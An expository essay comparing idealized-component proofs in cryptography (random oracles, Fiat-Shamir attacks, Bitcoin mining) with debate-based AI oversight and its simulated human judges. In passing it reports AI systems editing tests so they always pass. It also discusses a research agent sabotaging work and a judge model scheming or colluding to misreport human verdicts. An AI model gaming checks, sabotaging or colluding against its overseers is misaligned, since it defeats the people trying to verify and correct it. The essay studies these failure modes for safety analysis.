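# Training against imperfect overseers: a limit to the analogy between AI alignment and idealized proofs in cryptography

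## Proving a system safe with an ideal part, then replacing the part

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Much of it relies on supervision, in which a person or a program scores what an AI system produces and training changes the system to raise its scores. Theorems about supervision often assume a supervisor whose answers are always right. Cryptographers have worked with similar proofs since the early 1990s. They prove that a scheme is secure if one of its parts, the hash function, is ideal, then substitute a real hash function and attribute any remaining weakness to the substitution. Whether that reasoning carries over to alignment depends on how the two kinds of proof work, and the cryptographic kind is simpler.

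### Hash functions and random oracles

A hash function takes a string of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a password or a film. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives a digest with no visible relation to the first. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same digest.

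Many protocols need more from a hash function than these two properties, and the extra requirement is hard to define formally. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, gave the example of MD5, a hash function that attackers have since broken. Users expected it to have many good properties, but no formal definition covered more than a few of them. Bellare and Rogaway proposed treating the hash function as completely random in the proof.

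A random function is like a table that lists a digest, chosen by coin tosses, for every possible input. For 256-bit inputs, the table would have 2^256 rows, too many for anyone to store. The proof therefore leaves the table with an imaginary outside party, the random oracle. All parties, including the attacker, can query the same oracle. As Ribeiro's *The Random Oracle Model* describes it, the oracle answers a new query with a fresh random string and a repeated query with the same string as before. This setting is called the random oracle model.

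Bellare and Rogaway's method starts by defining security in a world where such an oracle exists. The designer then devises a protocol for that world and proves that it meets the definition. Finally, the designer replaces every query to the oracle with a computation of a real hash function. The oracle is an *idealized component*, a part that the proof assumes to be perfect, and replacing it with a real part is called *instantiation*.

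The mathematical proof does not cover replacing the oracle with a hash function, a step Bellare and Rogaway called "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They required the problem and the protocol to be independent of the hash function, but did not formally define "independent".

### A small example: committing to a secret

Alice and Bob want to toss a coin by exchanging messages, but neither trusts the other to report the result. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, solves this with a commitment, the digital counterpart of a locked box. Alice picks a bit, locks it in the box, and sends the box to Bob. Bob then announces his own bit. Alice opens the box, and the outcome is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The box must be *hiding*, so that Bob learns nothing about her bit before he chooses his, and *binding*, so that Alice cannot change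 her bit after she hears his.

Alice can use a hash function H to commit to a message m with little computation. She draws a random string r of λ bits and sends Bob c = H(m, r). To open the commitment, she reveals m and r, and Bob computes the hash and compares it with c. The random string is essential because without it Bob could hash "0" and "1" and see which digest matches c.

Now let a random oracle with λ-bit answers take the place of H, and suppose the attacker can make at most q queries.

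For hiding, the attacker names two messages, receives a commitment to one of them, and has to guess which. The oracle's answer on (m, r) is a random string unrelated to m, so the commitment is no help unless the attacker happens to query the oracle with the right r. After i wrong guesses at r, the next guess succeeds with probability at most 1/(2^λ − i). Adding this up over q queries gives

Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q).

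For binding, a cheating Alice needs two different messages that open the same commitment, and that means a collision. Her q queries bring back q random strings. They form fewer than q² pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−λ. A further 2^−λ covers the chance that she names an input she never queried and is lucky. So

Pr[two valid openings] ≤ (q² + 1)/2^λ.

With λ = 256 and an attacker who makes 2^80 queries, about a million billion billion, the advantage over a blind guess is around 2^−176 and the chance of a double opening is around 2^−96. These bounds depend on the number of queries but not on the attacker's computing power. More computation between queries doesn't help, because the oracle has no internal structure to analyze.

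A real hash function has structure. It is a short program, and the attacker has a copy. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) explains that the attacker can still evaluate the function at chosen points, but can also study the program and may exploit some regularity in it. The proof step that treats an unqueried value as "still random" also no longer holds literally, since every value of SHA-256 is already determined. After the replacement, the protocol is, in Bellare and Rogaway's words, "secure to the extent that h instantiates a random oracle".

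Ribeiro gives a simple example of a bad replacement. Two people share a secret key k and authenticate each message m with the tag H(k‖m), the hash of the key followed by the message. In the random oracle model, an attacker who makes q queries forges a tag with probability at most q/2^n plus a negligible term, where n is the length of the key. Many real hash functions, however, process their input block by block and carry the result forward. An attacker who sees the tag for m, and knows the lengths of k and m, can resume the computation where it stopped and produce a valid tag for a longer message without learning k. The proof is correct, but the forgery still works because it exploits the block-by-block construction, which a random oracle does not have.

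Cryptographers conclude from cases like this one that if a system is provably safe with an ideal component, then any failure of the real system comes from a flaw in the replacement. This may be called the *location claim*. Ribeiro states it for hash functions, where any attack on the protocol must exploit the structure of the real function. The claim is a popular reading of such proofs, not a theorem, and Canetti and colleagues constructed artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function.

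### Policies, overseers and training

In alignment, the system under study is usually a *policy*. For a language model, the policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. The *overseer* scores those outputs, and may be a person, another AI system or a suite of software tests. Its score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality the designer actually wants. Designers need a proxy because no one can measure the true reward directly on hard tasks.

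Having people score every output is slow and expensive, so developers seldom do it. In the usual form of training from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers then train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the policy on many inputs, scores the outputs with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

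Developers often don't use human opinion when a program can check the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts such checkable rewards (numerical solutions, machine-checked proofs, automated tests for code) among the main drivers of recent progress. These overseers also have gaps. The paper notes that in slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass.

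A simpler way to use an overseer, without any training, is *best-of-n* sampling. The developer draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all with the overseer, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, but the outputs that reach the user come from a different distribution, shifted towards those the overseer scores highly.

To compare methods like these, researchers measure how far the new distribution has moved from the starting one. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, then for an input x

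KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, it is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. The unit is the nat. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting policy spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers and the new policy always gives the same one, it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n it comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n when ties between the draws are rare, so that picking the best of 16 costs about 1.8 nats and the best of 1,000 about 5.9. A larger divergence leaves room for stronger selection in favour of the overseer's preferences, and for that reason KL divergence often serves as a gauge of *optimization pressure*. Developers also use it as a brake, by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts away from its starting point.

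### Human judgement as an oracle

Some tasks are too long for any person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can determine whether it is. But paying experts to read the whole document to produce one training label is impractical.

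Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a possible solution. Two AI systems argue over an answer. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for a person to judge. The person's verdict on that point decides which system wins, and training rewards the winner.

The protocol of Li and colleagues shows why a few human judgements can be enough. One debater, Alice, defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most papers in the field are correct and support it, and she lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If most papers do not, then at least a sixth of all the papers are falsely listed, and a random pick from her list is false with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Her opponent, Bob, challenges a paper drawn at random from the list, and Alice defends it with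 another list of evidence. This repeats for d levels, after which a person judges the last item. Bob catches a lie with probability at least 4^−d per run. With three levels and 99 items in each list, the full tree of evidence has 970,299 endpoints, but 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement, expose a false claim about 99 per cent of the time.

That figure depends on the person judging the last item correctly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras build this assumption into the mathematics as an oracle, a function that stands for human judgement and answers yes or no to questions from anyone in the model. They use an oracle because a person can be asked questions but can't be written down as a formula. Some of the strongest classical theorems about checking a powerful computer's work fail once the computation contains such a black box, but competition between two debaters restores much of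 what is lost. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgement as a black-box oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops the second debater but keeps the oracle, and its protocol covers only computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change.

We call the human oracle H. The verifier machine M is an idealized procedure that reaches the right answer by asking H a great many questions. For the contract, M might ask H about every sentence and every way two clauses could conflict, then combine the answers by fixed rules. We write M(H) for the result. Running M in full would require far too many questions, and the debate is a shortcut to the same answer.

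The argument for safety thus combines a theorem with an assumption. The theorem is that the debate gives the answer that M(H) would give. In the simplest case that Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat, where M takes T steps and uses S memory, the debaters need on the order of T log T steps and the verifier S log T. The number of questions to the human stays constant however large T becomes. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The assumption is that M(H) is safe, which no theorem about debate proves.

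How strong that assumption is depends on what H stands for. If H is real people, M has to cope with their mistakes. It can average out random errors by asking often enough. Repetition doesn't help with a systematic error, one that people make every time, so M would have to reach the answer through other questions. A designer is more likely to have a machine that is safe if H never errs, or errs only at random, and to run it with people who err systematically. This is another case of instantiation, with error-free judgement as the idealized component.

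The proofs do not account for errors in human judgement. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat the human judgements as defining what is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls H a "ground-truth oracle" and uses human judgement to reward both debaters. The theorems therefore allow for a highly skilled, dishonest debater but assume that the judge makes no mistakes for that debater to exploit.

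The commitment proof limits the attacker's queries to the ideal part, whereas debate needs to limit the verifier's queries, because each one takes a person's time. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's interpretation of their model, a debater that "queries" H predicts what a person would answer instead of asking one, using knowledge from pre-training or earlier debates. A debater that trains well is therefore also good at predicting its judge, including any mistakes the judge makes.

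### The real judge and the simulated judge

The most detailed attempt to turn these theorems into an argument about an actual AI system is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe in a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, working in an offline datacentre. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. Training by debate is meant to make the agent honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call their work a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and they do not think the argument is strong with current techniques.

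The case depends on four conditions. Training must have taught the agent to play the debate game well, and playing well must imply that its answers are mostly correct. The error rate must not rise during use, and a few errors must do no serious harm in the setting where the agent is used. The overseer matters most for the step from good play to correct answers. M is here a computation that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule at every endpoint. This step requires a proof that debate approximates M, and then reasons to believe that M's outputs are mostly true.

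The sketch uses a simulated human judge, S, at the endpoints to decide who wins each debate, because a person could not keep up with the number of verdicts that training requires. S imitates human judgement, H. The sketch needs two claims to link the reward to the facts: that H has bounded systematic error with respect to reality, and that S has bounded systematic error with respect to H.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the human link with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers, but success there may not transfer to fields without known answers, where researchers can only look for biases they already know about. Their main worry about the simulated link is that the judge model might scheme, deliberately misreporting human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They set random errors aside because these should average out over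 training. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the same institute, UK AISI, lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate.

The sketch replaces the ideal judge twice, once with people and once with a model of people. If both replacements were good enough, the theorem's safety guarantee would apply to the finished system. A cryptographer would recognize this outline and might conclude that, if the proof is sound, any failure of the finished system must come from an error in H or S.

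The two cases differ once the ideal part is replaced. In the account of Canetti and colleagues, a set-up phase permanently fixes the hash function and gives everyone its description. Attackers may study a function such as SHA-256 for decades, but Alice's commitment scheme does not change in response to what the function returns. A policy, by contrast, is produced by training against its overseer. Each round makes the outputs that S scored highly more probable, and does so equally whether or not the scores were deserved. This raises the question of whether the location claim still holds when the replacement's errors have shaped the system that the proof was about.

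## Where a failure must lie after such a proof, and how this fails in cryptography

People who rely on a proof with an idealized component often draw three conclusions. The *location claim* is that any failure of the real system comes from a flaw in the component that replaces the idealized one. The *size claim* is that the remaining risk is small, because such flaws are rare or hard to find. The *repair claim* is that patching the flawed component, or replacing it with a better one, makes the system safe again. Someone who accepts all three can respond to a broken protocol by leaving the problem to the people who design hash functions, without changing the protocol itself.

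A proof in the random oracle model supports part of the claim about where a failure must lie. An attack that uses the hash function as a black box only submits inputs and reads the digests. If it works equally well whatever function produces those digests, it would also work against a random oracle, which the proof rules out. A successful attack on the real system must therefore use some fact about the real function that is not true of a random one, such as the block-by-block construction that made the forged tag possible.

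Under the location claim, this fact is also a flaw, meaning something that a better hash function would not have. But every real hash function, unlike a random one, is a short program that anyone can copy, send as a message or run inside another program. No designer can remove that property, and an attacker can break some protocols using it alone.

The proof gives little support to the size claim. A bound such as (q² + 1)/2^λ limits an attacker's chance of success against a table of coin tosses. It has no term for the chance that someone finds a weakness in SHA-256. Confidence in SHA-256 comes mostly from years of failed attacks. In the conclusions of the paper by Canetti and colleagues, Shai Halevi argued that the proof may help indirectly, because the attacks it excludes often seem to be the easier ones to find, so any that remain may take longer to discover.

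The repair claim is true in some cases. Zhandry, in *Augmented Random Oracles*, sorted the known failures of random oracle proofs by type. When a particular protocol fails with a particular hash function, as with the forged tag, using a hash function with a sounder construction generally seems to fix this. But a random oracle proof does not guarantee that a suitable replacement exists.

### Protocols that no hash function can make safe

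Canetti and colleagues began with a protocol that can be built for any public function f, such as SHA-256, and that fails when f replaces the random oracle. One party holds a secret. When it receives a message m, it queries the oracle on m and reveals the secret if the answer equals f(m). With a random oracle, the two values match only by chance. For 256-bit answers, an attacker who sends 2^80 messages obtains the secret with a probability of about 2^−176. If f replaces the oracle, the party compares f(m) with f(m) and reveals the secret on the first message.

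The function f may be an excellent hash function. The problem arises because the protocol refers to f, and using a different function would avoid it. A *function family*, a large collection of functions each identified by a string s called the seed, enforces the independence that Bellare and Rogaway had asked for. The designer fixes the protocol first. At set-up, someone draws a seed at random and publishes it, and everyone then uses the function f_s. The simple trap no longer works, because the designer cannot know which function to write into it.

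Many protocols require that it be hard to find an input that has some rare relation to its own digest. Canetti and colleagues call a relation *evasive* if nobody with access to a random oracle can feasibly find an input that satisfies it. For example, "the digest is all zeros" is evasive, but "the digest begins with a zero" is not, because half of all inputs satisfy it. They call a function family *correlation intractable* if an attacker who knows the seed still cannot feasibly satisfy any evasive relation. They proved that no function family meets this requirement, even though it looks modest.

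To prove this for a given family, let the relation R contain every pair (s, f_s(s)), in which the input is a seed s and the output is the digest that the seed's own function gives for s. Each input has at most one qualifying output, so with a random oracle whose answers have ℓ bits, each query succeeds with probability at most 2^−ℓ, and R is evasive. With the real function, the attacker can copy the public seed s, which describes the function, and submit it as the input without understanding how the function works. The digest is f_s(s) by definition, so the pair always belongs to R.

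Canetti and colleagues then used this to attack digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key produces and anyone can check with a public key. They modified a secure scheme so that, before signing a message, the signer tests whether the message and its digest satisfy R, and reveals the secret key if they do. With a random oracle, nobody can find a message that passes this test, so the scheme remains secure. But an attacker facing the real family can get the key by asking for a signature on the seed.

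This trap works against only one family. To cover all of them, the designer numbers every function family that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The signer reads each message as a pair (i, s), meaning the function with seed s in family i, and tests whether the digest equals that function's value on the pair. Whichever family the users choose, the attacker sends its number and the seed. But the signer must then be ready to run any efficient program, and no single time limit covers them all. In the final version, the attacker attaches a short proof that the test would succeed, which the signer can check quickly instead of running the test.

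The resulting signature scheme is secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real function family. Canetti and colleagues gave a similar construction for encryption and noted that the technique applies to practically any cryptographic task. For these schemes the repair claim fails, because no replacement hash function works. The location claim also fails, since it makes little sense to blame a particular hash function for a failure that would occur with any other.

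Zhandry also found evidence that no hash function is at least as good as every other, so even a careful designer may have no best function to choose. Two natural security properties can each be achieved by some real function, but no single function can have both, assuming that a strong form of program obfuscation exists. Replacing a hash function to gain one property may therefore mean losing another.

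Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that the result applied to schemes in the literature. No sensible designer would write a scheme that tells the signer to hand over the key. For more than two decades, many cryptographers saw the schemes' unnaturalness as a good reason to carry on as before.

### Replacing a verifier's coin tosses

The main practical challenge to that view concerns the Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. It lets someone prove a claim to strangers without exchanging messages with them. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) illustrates it with a student who has solved 100 homework problems. The student locks each answer in a box, the professor draws ten numbers from a hat, and the student opens those ten boxes. If half the answers are wrong, all ten opened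 answers will be right only about once in 1,700 tries. The student has to lock the boxes before the draw, because anyone who knew the numbers in advance would need to solve only those ten problems.

An audience cannot tell whether the professor and the student colluded. Fiat and Shamir solved this by computing the challenges as a hash of what the student has already committed to. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the audience no longer has to trust the professor. Cheating still looks hopeless, because changing an answer changes the commitment and therefore the challenges. A cheat can try again with new commitments, but this rarely helps. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, the cryptographer Matthew Green considers a system in which one challenge out of 2^256 would let a false statement pass. Even 2^50 attempts would produce that challenge with probability 2^−206.

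David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure in the random oracle model. In the early 2000s, other researchers constructed protocols for which it fails with every hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. Meanwhile, the transform came into wider use, including in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Blockchains are too slow to do all their own computing, so they hand much of it to untrusted outside computers and require a Fiat-Shamir proof that each result is correct.

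*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a proof system of this kind that was designed for ordinary use. The system builds on the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol. The prover wants to show that a circuit C, a computation laid out in layers of additions and multiplications, outputs y for some secret input w. The verifier keeps only a short digest of C. The prover commits to w and states y, and the verifier then tests the claim at a random point.

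For an output of two numbers (a, b), the verifier draws the straight line that has height a at position 0 and height b at position 1. If the prover claims a false output, the claimed line differs from the true one, and two different lines meet in at most one place. The verifier then picks a random position r and asks about the height there. If the arithmetic uses about 2^128 different numbers, a false claim passes this step with probability about 2^−128. The protocol then works back through the layers of the circuit to the input, checking at each layer that the claimed values are consistent.

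The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the random r with a hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment to w. A cheating prover wants a circuit whose true line meets the false one at r. Writing r into the circuit does not work, because any change to the circuit changes its digest and therefore r.

Khovratovich and colleagues avoided this circle by letting the circuit calculate r when it runs. Their circuit C* treats its secret input as the digest of some circuit. It computes the commitment to that input, then hashes the digest, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment together to get γ. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1), which can never be (0, 0) because the two numbers differ by one. The cheating prover gives C*'s own digest as the secret input, so the circuit performs the same calculation as the verifier and γ equals r.

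Suppose γ is 37. The circuit outputs (37, 36), and the line through these values has height 37 − X at position X. The line for the false output (0, 0) has height zero everywhere, so the two lines meet at position 37, which is where the verifier checks. The prover can follow the protocol honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts a false statement every time. In the interactive protocol, the same circuit would be harmless because the verifier would choose r at random after the prover had committed to everything.

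Khovratovich and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for every hash function and commitment scheme, the proof system accepts a false statement if it allows circuits deep enough to compute both. An obvious remaining defence is to reject circuits with an output as odd as (γ, γ − 1).

The second theorem deals with that defence. For almost any circuit C, and for an input and a false output y* of the attacker's choice, the attacker can efficiently build another circuit that computes the same function as C and produce an accepted proof that it outputs y* on that input. The new circuit computes γ and γ − 1 alongside the correct output y, then returns y if those two numbers differ and y* if they are equal. They always differ, so the circuit always returns y. In the proof, however, the attacker claims that both numbers were zero, and the verifier checks at a point where the claimed and true values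 agree. A program for grading homework could give every student the right grade and still allow a cheat to "prove" that wrong answers had passed. Testing the program would not reveal the problem, because its outputs are all correct.

### Patches and further attacks

The company Polyhedra sold a version of this proof system under the name Expander. Khovratovich and colleagues warned the company before publication, and it quickly released a patch based on their suggestions. Their main suggestion was to ensure that the circuits being checked are too simple to compute the hash function, either by making the hash function deeper or by making the circuits shallower. They did not know how to attack a system with this protection, but they left open whether it is secure. Banning circuits that visibly contain the hash function is not enough, because they also described a general-purpose circuit that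 runs any program it receives as data, and the hash function can be supplied as part of that input.

Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, considered a limit on circuits "highly impractical" because engineers want hash functions to be simple and fast, and build proof systems to handle large computations. Arnon and Yogev proposed adding a puzzle that the prover must solve before computing the challenge. Solving it takes more work than the circuit can do, but checking the solution is easy, so the verifier's task hardly grows. They proved the method secure against a broad family of attacks, though so far only for protocols with three messages, and warned that an attacker might find another way to use the code of the real hash function.

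*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program first generates the statement to be proved, as a list of equations. If the attacker controls the program and the conversion to equations is flexible enough, the attacker can again prove falsehoods. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. To prevent the attack, Fenzi computes the first challenge from the finished statement instead of from the program that generates it, and proves that the resulting system is as sound as the same protocol applied directly to the equations.

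Other failures have a more ordinary cause. OtterSec (2026), a security firm, broke six proof systems whose code built the challenges incorrectly. Every value that affects a check has to go into the hash before the verifier derives the challenge for that check. If the code leaves one out, the prover can adjust it after seeing the challenge. The hash function may be perfect and the proof about the interactive protocol correct, but the code that connects them is faulty. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for internet engineers, specifies how to encode messages for the hash, and a common specification may reduce such mistakes. The location claim has to take these bugs into account, because putting a real part into a system usually involves more than exchanging one function for another.

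### What a random oracle proof is worth

Cryptographers still disagree about how much this matters. In *The Random Oracle Model: A Twenty-Year Retrospective*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued that there was no evidence that a protocol is weaker in practice because its proof needs a random oracle. They also described several cases in which researchers who redesigned a protocol to avoid random oracles introduced weaknesses that the original did not have. A protocol with a proof in a more realistic model may therefore be worse overall than one whose proof needs a random oracle.

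That retrospective appeared ten years before the attack on GKR, but many experts remain calm. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called the new situations "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and did not expect practical attacks to follow, although he accepted that the result rules out a general security proof for the transform. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, Green, a long-standing critic of the random oracle model, described the attack as real but "wildly contrived". Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that he worried more about implementation bugs in the near term. He said users are unlikely to choose a program that contains the malicious part, since other programs would probably be more efficient.

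The critics reply that attackers can contrive things too. The 1998 construction required the protocol's designer to build in the flaw, but the 2025 attack works on an ordinary protocol, with the attacker supplying a contrived circuit. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might insert the malicious part unnoticed. Yogev thought that someone could use the attack to steal money. Khovratovich and colleagues added that circuits which compute the hash function are common in practice. Some systems prove that they have correctly checked an earlier proof, so their circuits must include the hash function that the earlier proof used.

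This reply weakens the defence based on contrivance but does not show that the danger is large. An attacker still has to persuade someone to accept a particular circuit, and none of these sources reports a theft by this method. The practical record is therefore still decent evidence for the size claim in older, simpler uses of hash functions. It is weaker evidence for systems that accept programs from strangers, because these are newer and give an attacker much more freedom.

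The disagreement divided even the three people who proved the 1998 theorem, and they ended their paper with separate conclusions. Halevi found the method useful for engineering and preferred standards with a random oracle proof to standards without one. Oded Goldreich saw it as a sanity check that should rule out schemes that fail in the random oracle model, but he thought that passing showed little. Ran Canetti considered the model a bad abstraction, because almost any secure protocol can be altered slightly so that it stays secure with the oracle but fails with every real function.

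Canetti's conclusion also raised a difficulty for the location claim. Many security proofs show that anyone who breaks the protocol could also solve a well-known hard problem. If someone does break it, cryptographers can infer that the problem is easier than they thought. They can't infer this when the proof uses a random oracle, because someone might break every real version of the protocol even though the hard problem is no easier, and the proof would not help cryptographers find the cause.

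### When inputs can depend on the hash function

Arnon and Yogev traced the failure to the order in which the usual proof introduces its parts. The proof starts with a fixed interactive protocol, then adds the random oracle that supplies the challenges. The circuit has no access to this oracle, so it cannot depend on the challenges in advance. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, the circuit can contain that function.

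To study this, Arnon and Yogev kept the oracle perfectly random but allowed circuits to query it. The ordinary Fiat-Shamir transform is insecure in that setting. This is stronger evidence against the location claim than an attack on any real hash function, because the system fails with the ideal oracle still in place. It fails because the input can use the oracle, which breaks the assumption that inputs and challenges are unrelated.

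Zhandry reached a similar diagnosis. Every known case in which a protocol fails with all hash functions depends on giving the function's code to some other tool, such as a proof system or a program that obfuscates code. A random oracle has no code, so Zhandry added a second oracle to the model, which represents such tools and can run programs that query the first. The Fiat-Shamir transform is secure in this richer model if the original interactive proof holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The GKR-based system does not meet that condition, because its commitments bind only provers with limited computing power.

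Some protection is possible if the hash function is more complex than anything the input can express. Canetti and colleagues reported such a result by Kobbi Nissim. Suppose the designer knows beforehand which evasive relation the attacker wants to satisfy, and a computer can test for it efficiently. The designer can then fill a long seed with many random candidate digests and have the function return the first one that does not satisfy the relation. With enough candidates, an attacker who knows the whole seed has only a negligible chance of success. The method also requires the designer to limit the length of inputs. It does not contradict the general theorem, which allows the attacker's relation to depend on the function.

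The reliability of the claim that a failure must lie in the hash function depends on what an attacker may submit. Fiat and Shamir originally applied their method to identification schemes built around specific numerical problems, which left no place to insert a program. Khovratovich and colleagues noted that their attack does not seem to apply when GKR is used only for very simple circuits with one standard form. In such cases, it is still sensible to look first for the cause of a failure in the hash function. But a system that accepts any program also accepts programs written with its hash function in mind, and it can then fail even if the hash function has no flaw that a better one would avoid.

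## In what sense a hash function is passive

Cryptanalysts have studied SHA-256 for more than two decades, and Bitcoin miners run it about 10^21 times a second. Very few pieces of software face more hostile attention. Calling SHA-256 passive, in contrast to an overseer that a model is trained against, therefore cannot mean that nobody is looking for its flaws.

### Four properties

A component is *passive* against a particular search if four conditions hold. The component is *fixed* if its output for every possible input is set before the search begins and the searcher cannot change it. Its flaws are *unrewarded* if the process that builds the surrounding system does not favour behaviour that exploits them. The search is *unguided* if an input that almost succeeds does not help the searcher find one that does. It is *predictable* if anyone can calculate beforehand how many attempts brute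 force will need on average.

How people use a component determines whether it is fixed and its flaws go unrewarded, but it is mainly the function that determines whether a search is unguided and takes a known number of attempts on average. A random oracle guarantees both properties of the search. Someone who has found an input whose digest begins with 78 zeros is no closer to finding one that begins with 79, and will need about 2^79 attempts. For a real hash function, these two properties are conjectures, and an analyst can refute them even if nobody has changed the function.

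The definition refers to a particular search because a function can be passive against one search but not another. For example, finding a collision is a different task from finding an input that produces a given digest.

### Bitcoin mining as selection against SHA-256

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of payments to a shared ledger. A miner assembles an 80-byte header that summarizes the block and includes some bytes the miner can vary. The miner applies SHA-256 to the header twice and reads the result as a number. If the number is below a target, the miner may add the block and collect a reward. Otherwise the miner changes the header and tries again.

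Mining is best-of-n selection in which the hash function scores the candidates. The protocol is designed to require a lot of computing, so that the ledger is hard to rewrite, and it uses a low digest as a proxy for that work. If a flaw in SHA-256 let miners find low digests with much less computing, they could satisfy the proxy without doing the work.

The network expresses its target as a difficulty, D. When D is 1, the target is about 2^224. There are 2^256 possible digests, so one in 2^32 falls below it. The target shrinks in proportion as D grows, and the expected number of hashes per block is therefore

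n ≈ D × 2^32.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At that difficulty, miners try about n = 6.2 × 10^23 hashes per block. The logarithm of n is 79.0 in bits (log₂ n) or 54.8 in nats (ln n). The figure in nats is also the KL divergence of winning headers from the headers that miners try, because selection makes each header that meets the target n times as likely as before.

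Mining also lacks one of the four properties, because it rewards flaws. The network pays 3.125 new bitcoins per block, worth about $187,000 in late November 2026, however the miner obtained the low digest. Anyone who found a shortcut could profit from it every day. Mining therefore comes close to testing what strong selection does to a component when the component is still fixed, the search is unguided, and each attempt costs money.

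As far as anyone can tell, miners succeed at the rate expected if the hash function were ideal. The network's published speed cannot prove this, because it is inferred from how fast blocks arrive. A secret shortcut would raise BTC Mining Markets' average of 1,038 billion billion hashes a second just as extra machines would.

Payments to miners are better evidence. Many miners belong to pools that combine their machines and share the income. Under one common contract, the pool pays a fixed sum for each digest that falls below a much easier target, whether or not it wins a block. If the hash function were ideal, a machine that makes 10^15 hashes a second would find a block about once every 7,200 days, which works out to 0.000433 bitcoins a day. BTC Mining Markets lists the same rate. If digests that met the easier target won blocks less often than this calculation assumes, pools with such contracts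 would lose money.

The gaps between blocks are another check. If miners could make progress towards a winning header, their chance of success would rise the longer they worked on a block, and very long gaps would hardly ever occur. In a pure lottery with a ten-minute average, a gap of 98 minutes and 19 seconds has a probability of e^−9.83, or about one in 18,600. The network had such a gap on 26 November 2026, the 69th longest since 2011 according to a count by Alex Thorn of the investment firm Galaxy Digital in 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). Miners have added roughly 877,000 blocks since the start of 2011, so we would expect about 47 gaps at least that long from a pure lottery.

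The actual number is somewhat higher, probably because miners sometimes switch off machines, which slows blocks until the difficulty adjusts. In the first half of November, blocks arrived 11 minutes and 1 second apart on average, which makes such long gaps two and a half times as likely. This test is rough, but its result counts against any method that lets miners build on near misses.

The pressure has produced one notable optimization, AsicBoost, which Timo Hanke described in 2016. It reuses part of the SHA-256 calculation for several headers and speeds up mining by about 20 per cent. Each hash takes less computation, but a block still needs the same number of hashes. The gain is equivalent to about a quarter of a bit, compared with the 79 bits of selection.

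### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

A brute-force search for a collision in a 128-bit hash function such as MD5 should take about 2^64 hashes. In 2004, thirteen years after Ronald Rivest designed MD5, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented collisions that had taken about an hour to find on a large computer. Later methods took seconds on a laptop.

Wang's team took pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits and followed the differences through the function's steps. If certain intermediate bits have the right values, later steps cancel the differences and the two digests agree. An analyst can write down these conditions, adjust the messages to meet many of them directly, and leave the rest to chance. The search is guided, because a pair that meets most of the conditions is a good place to continue, and it takes far less computation than brute force.

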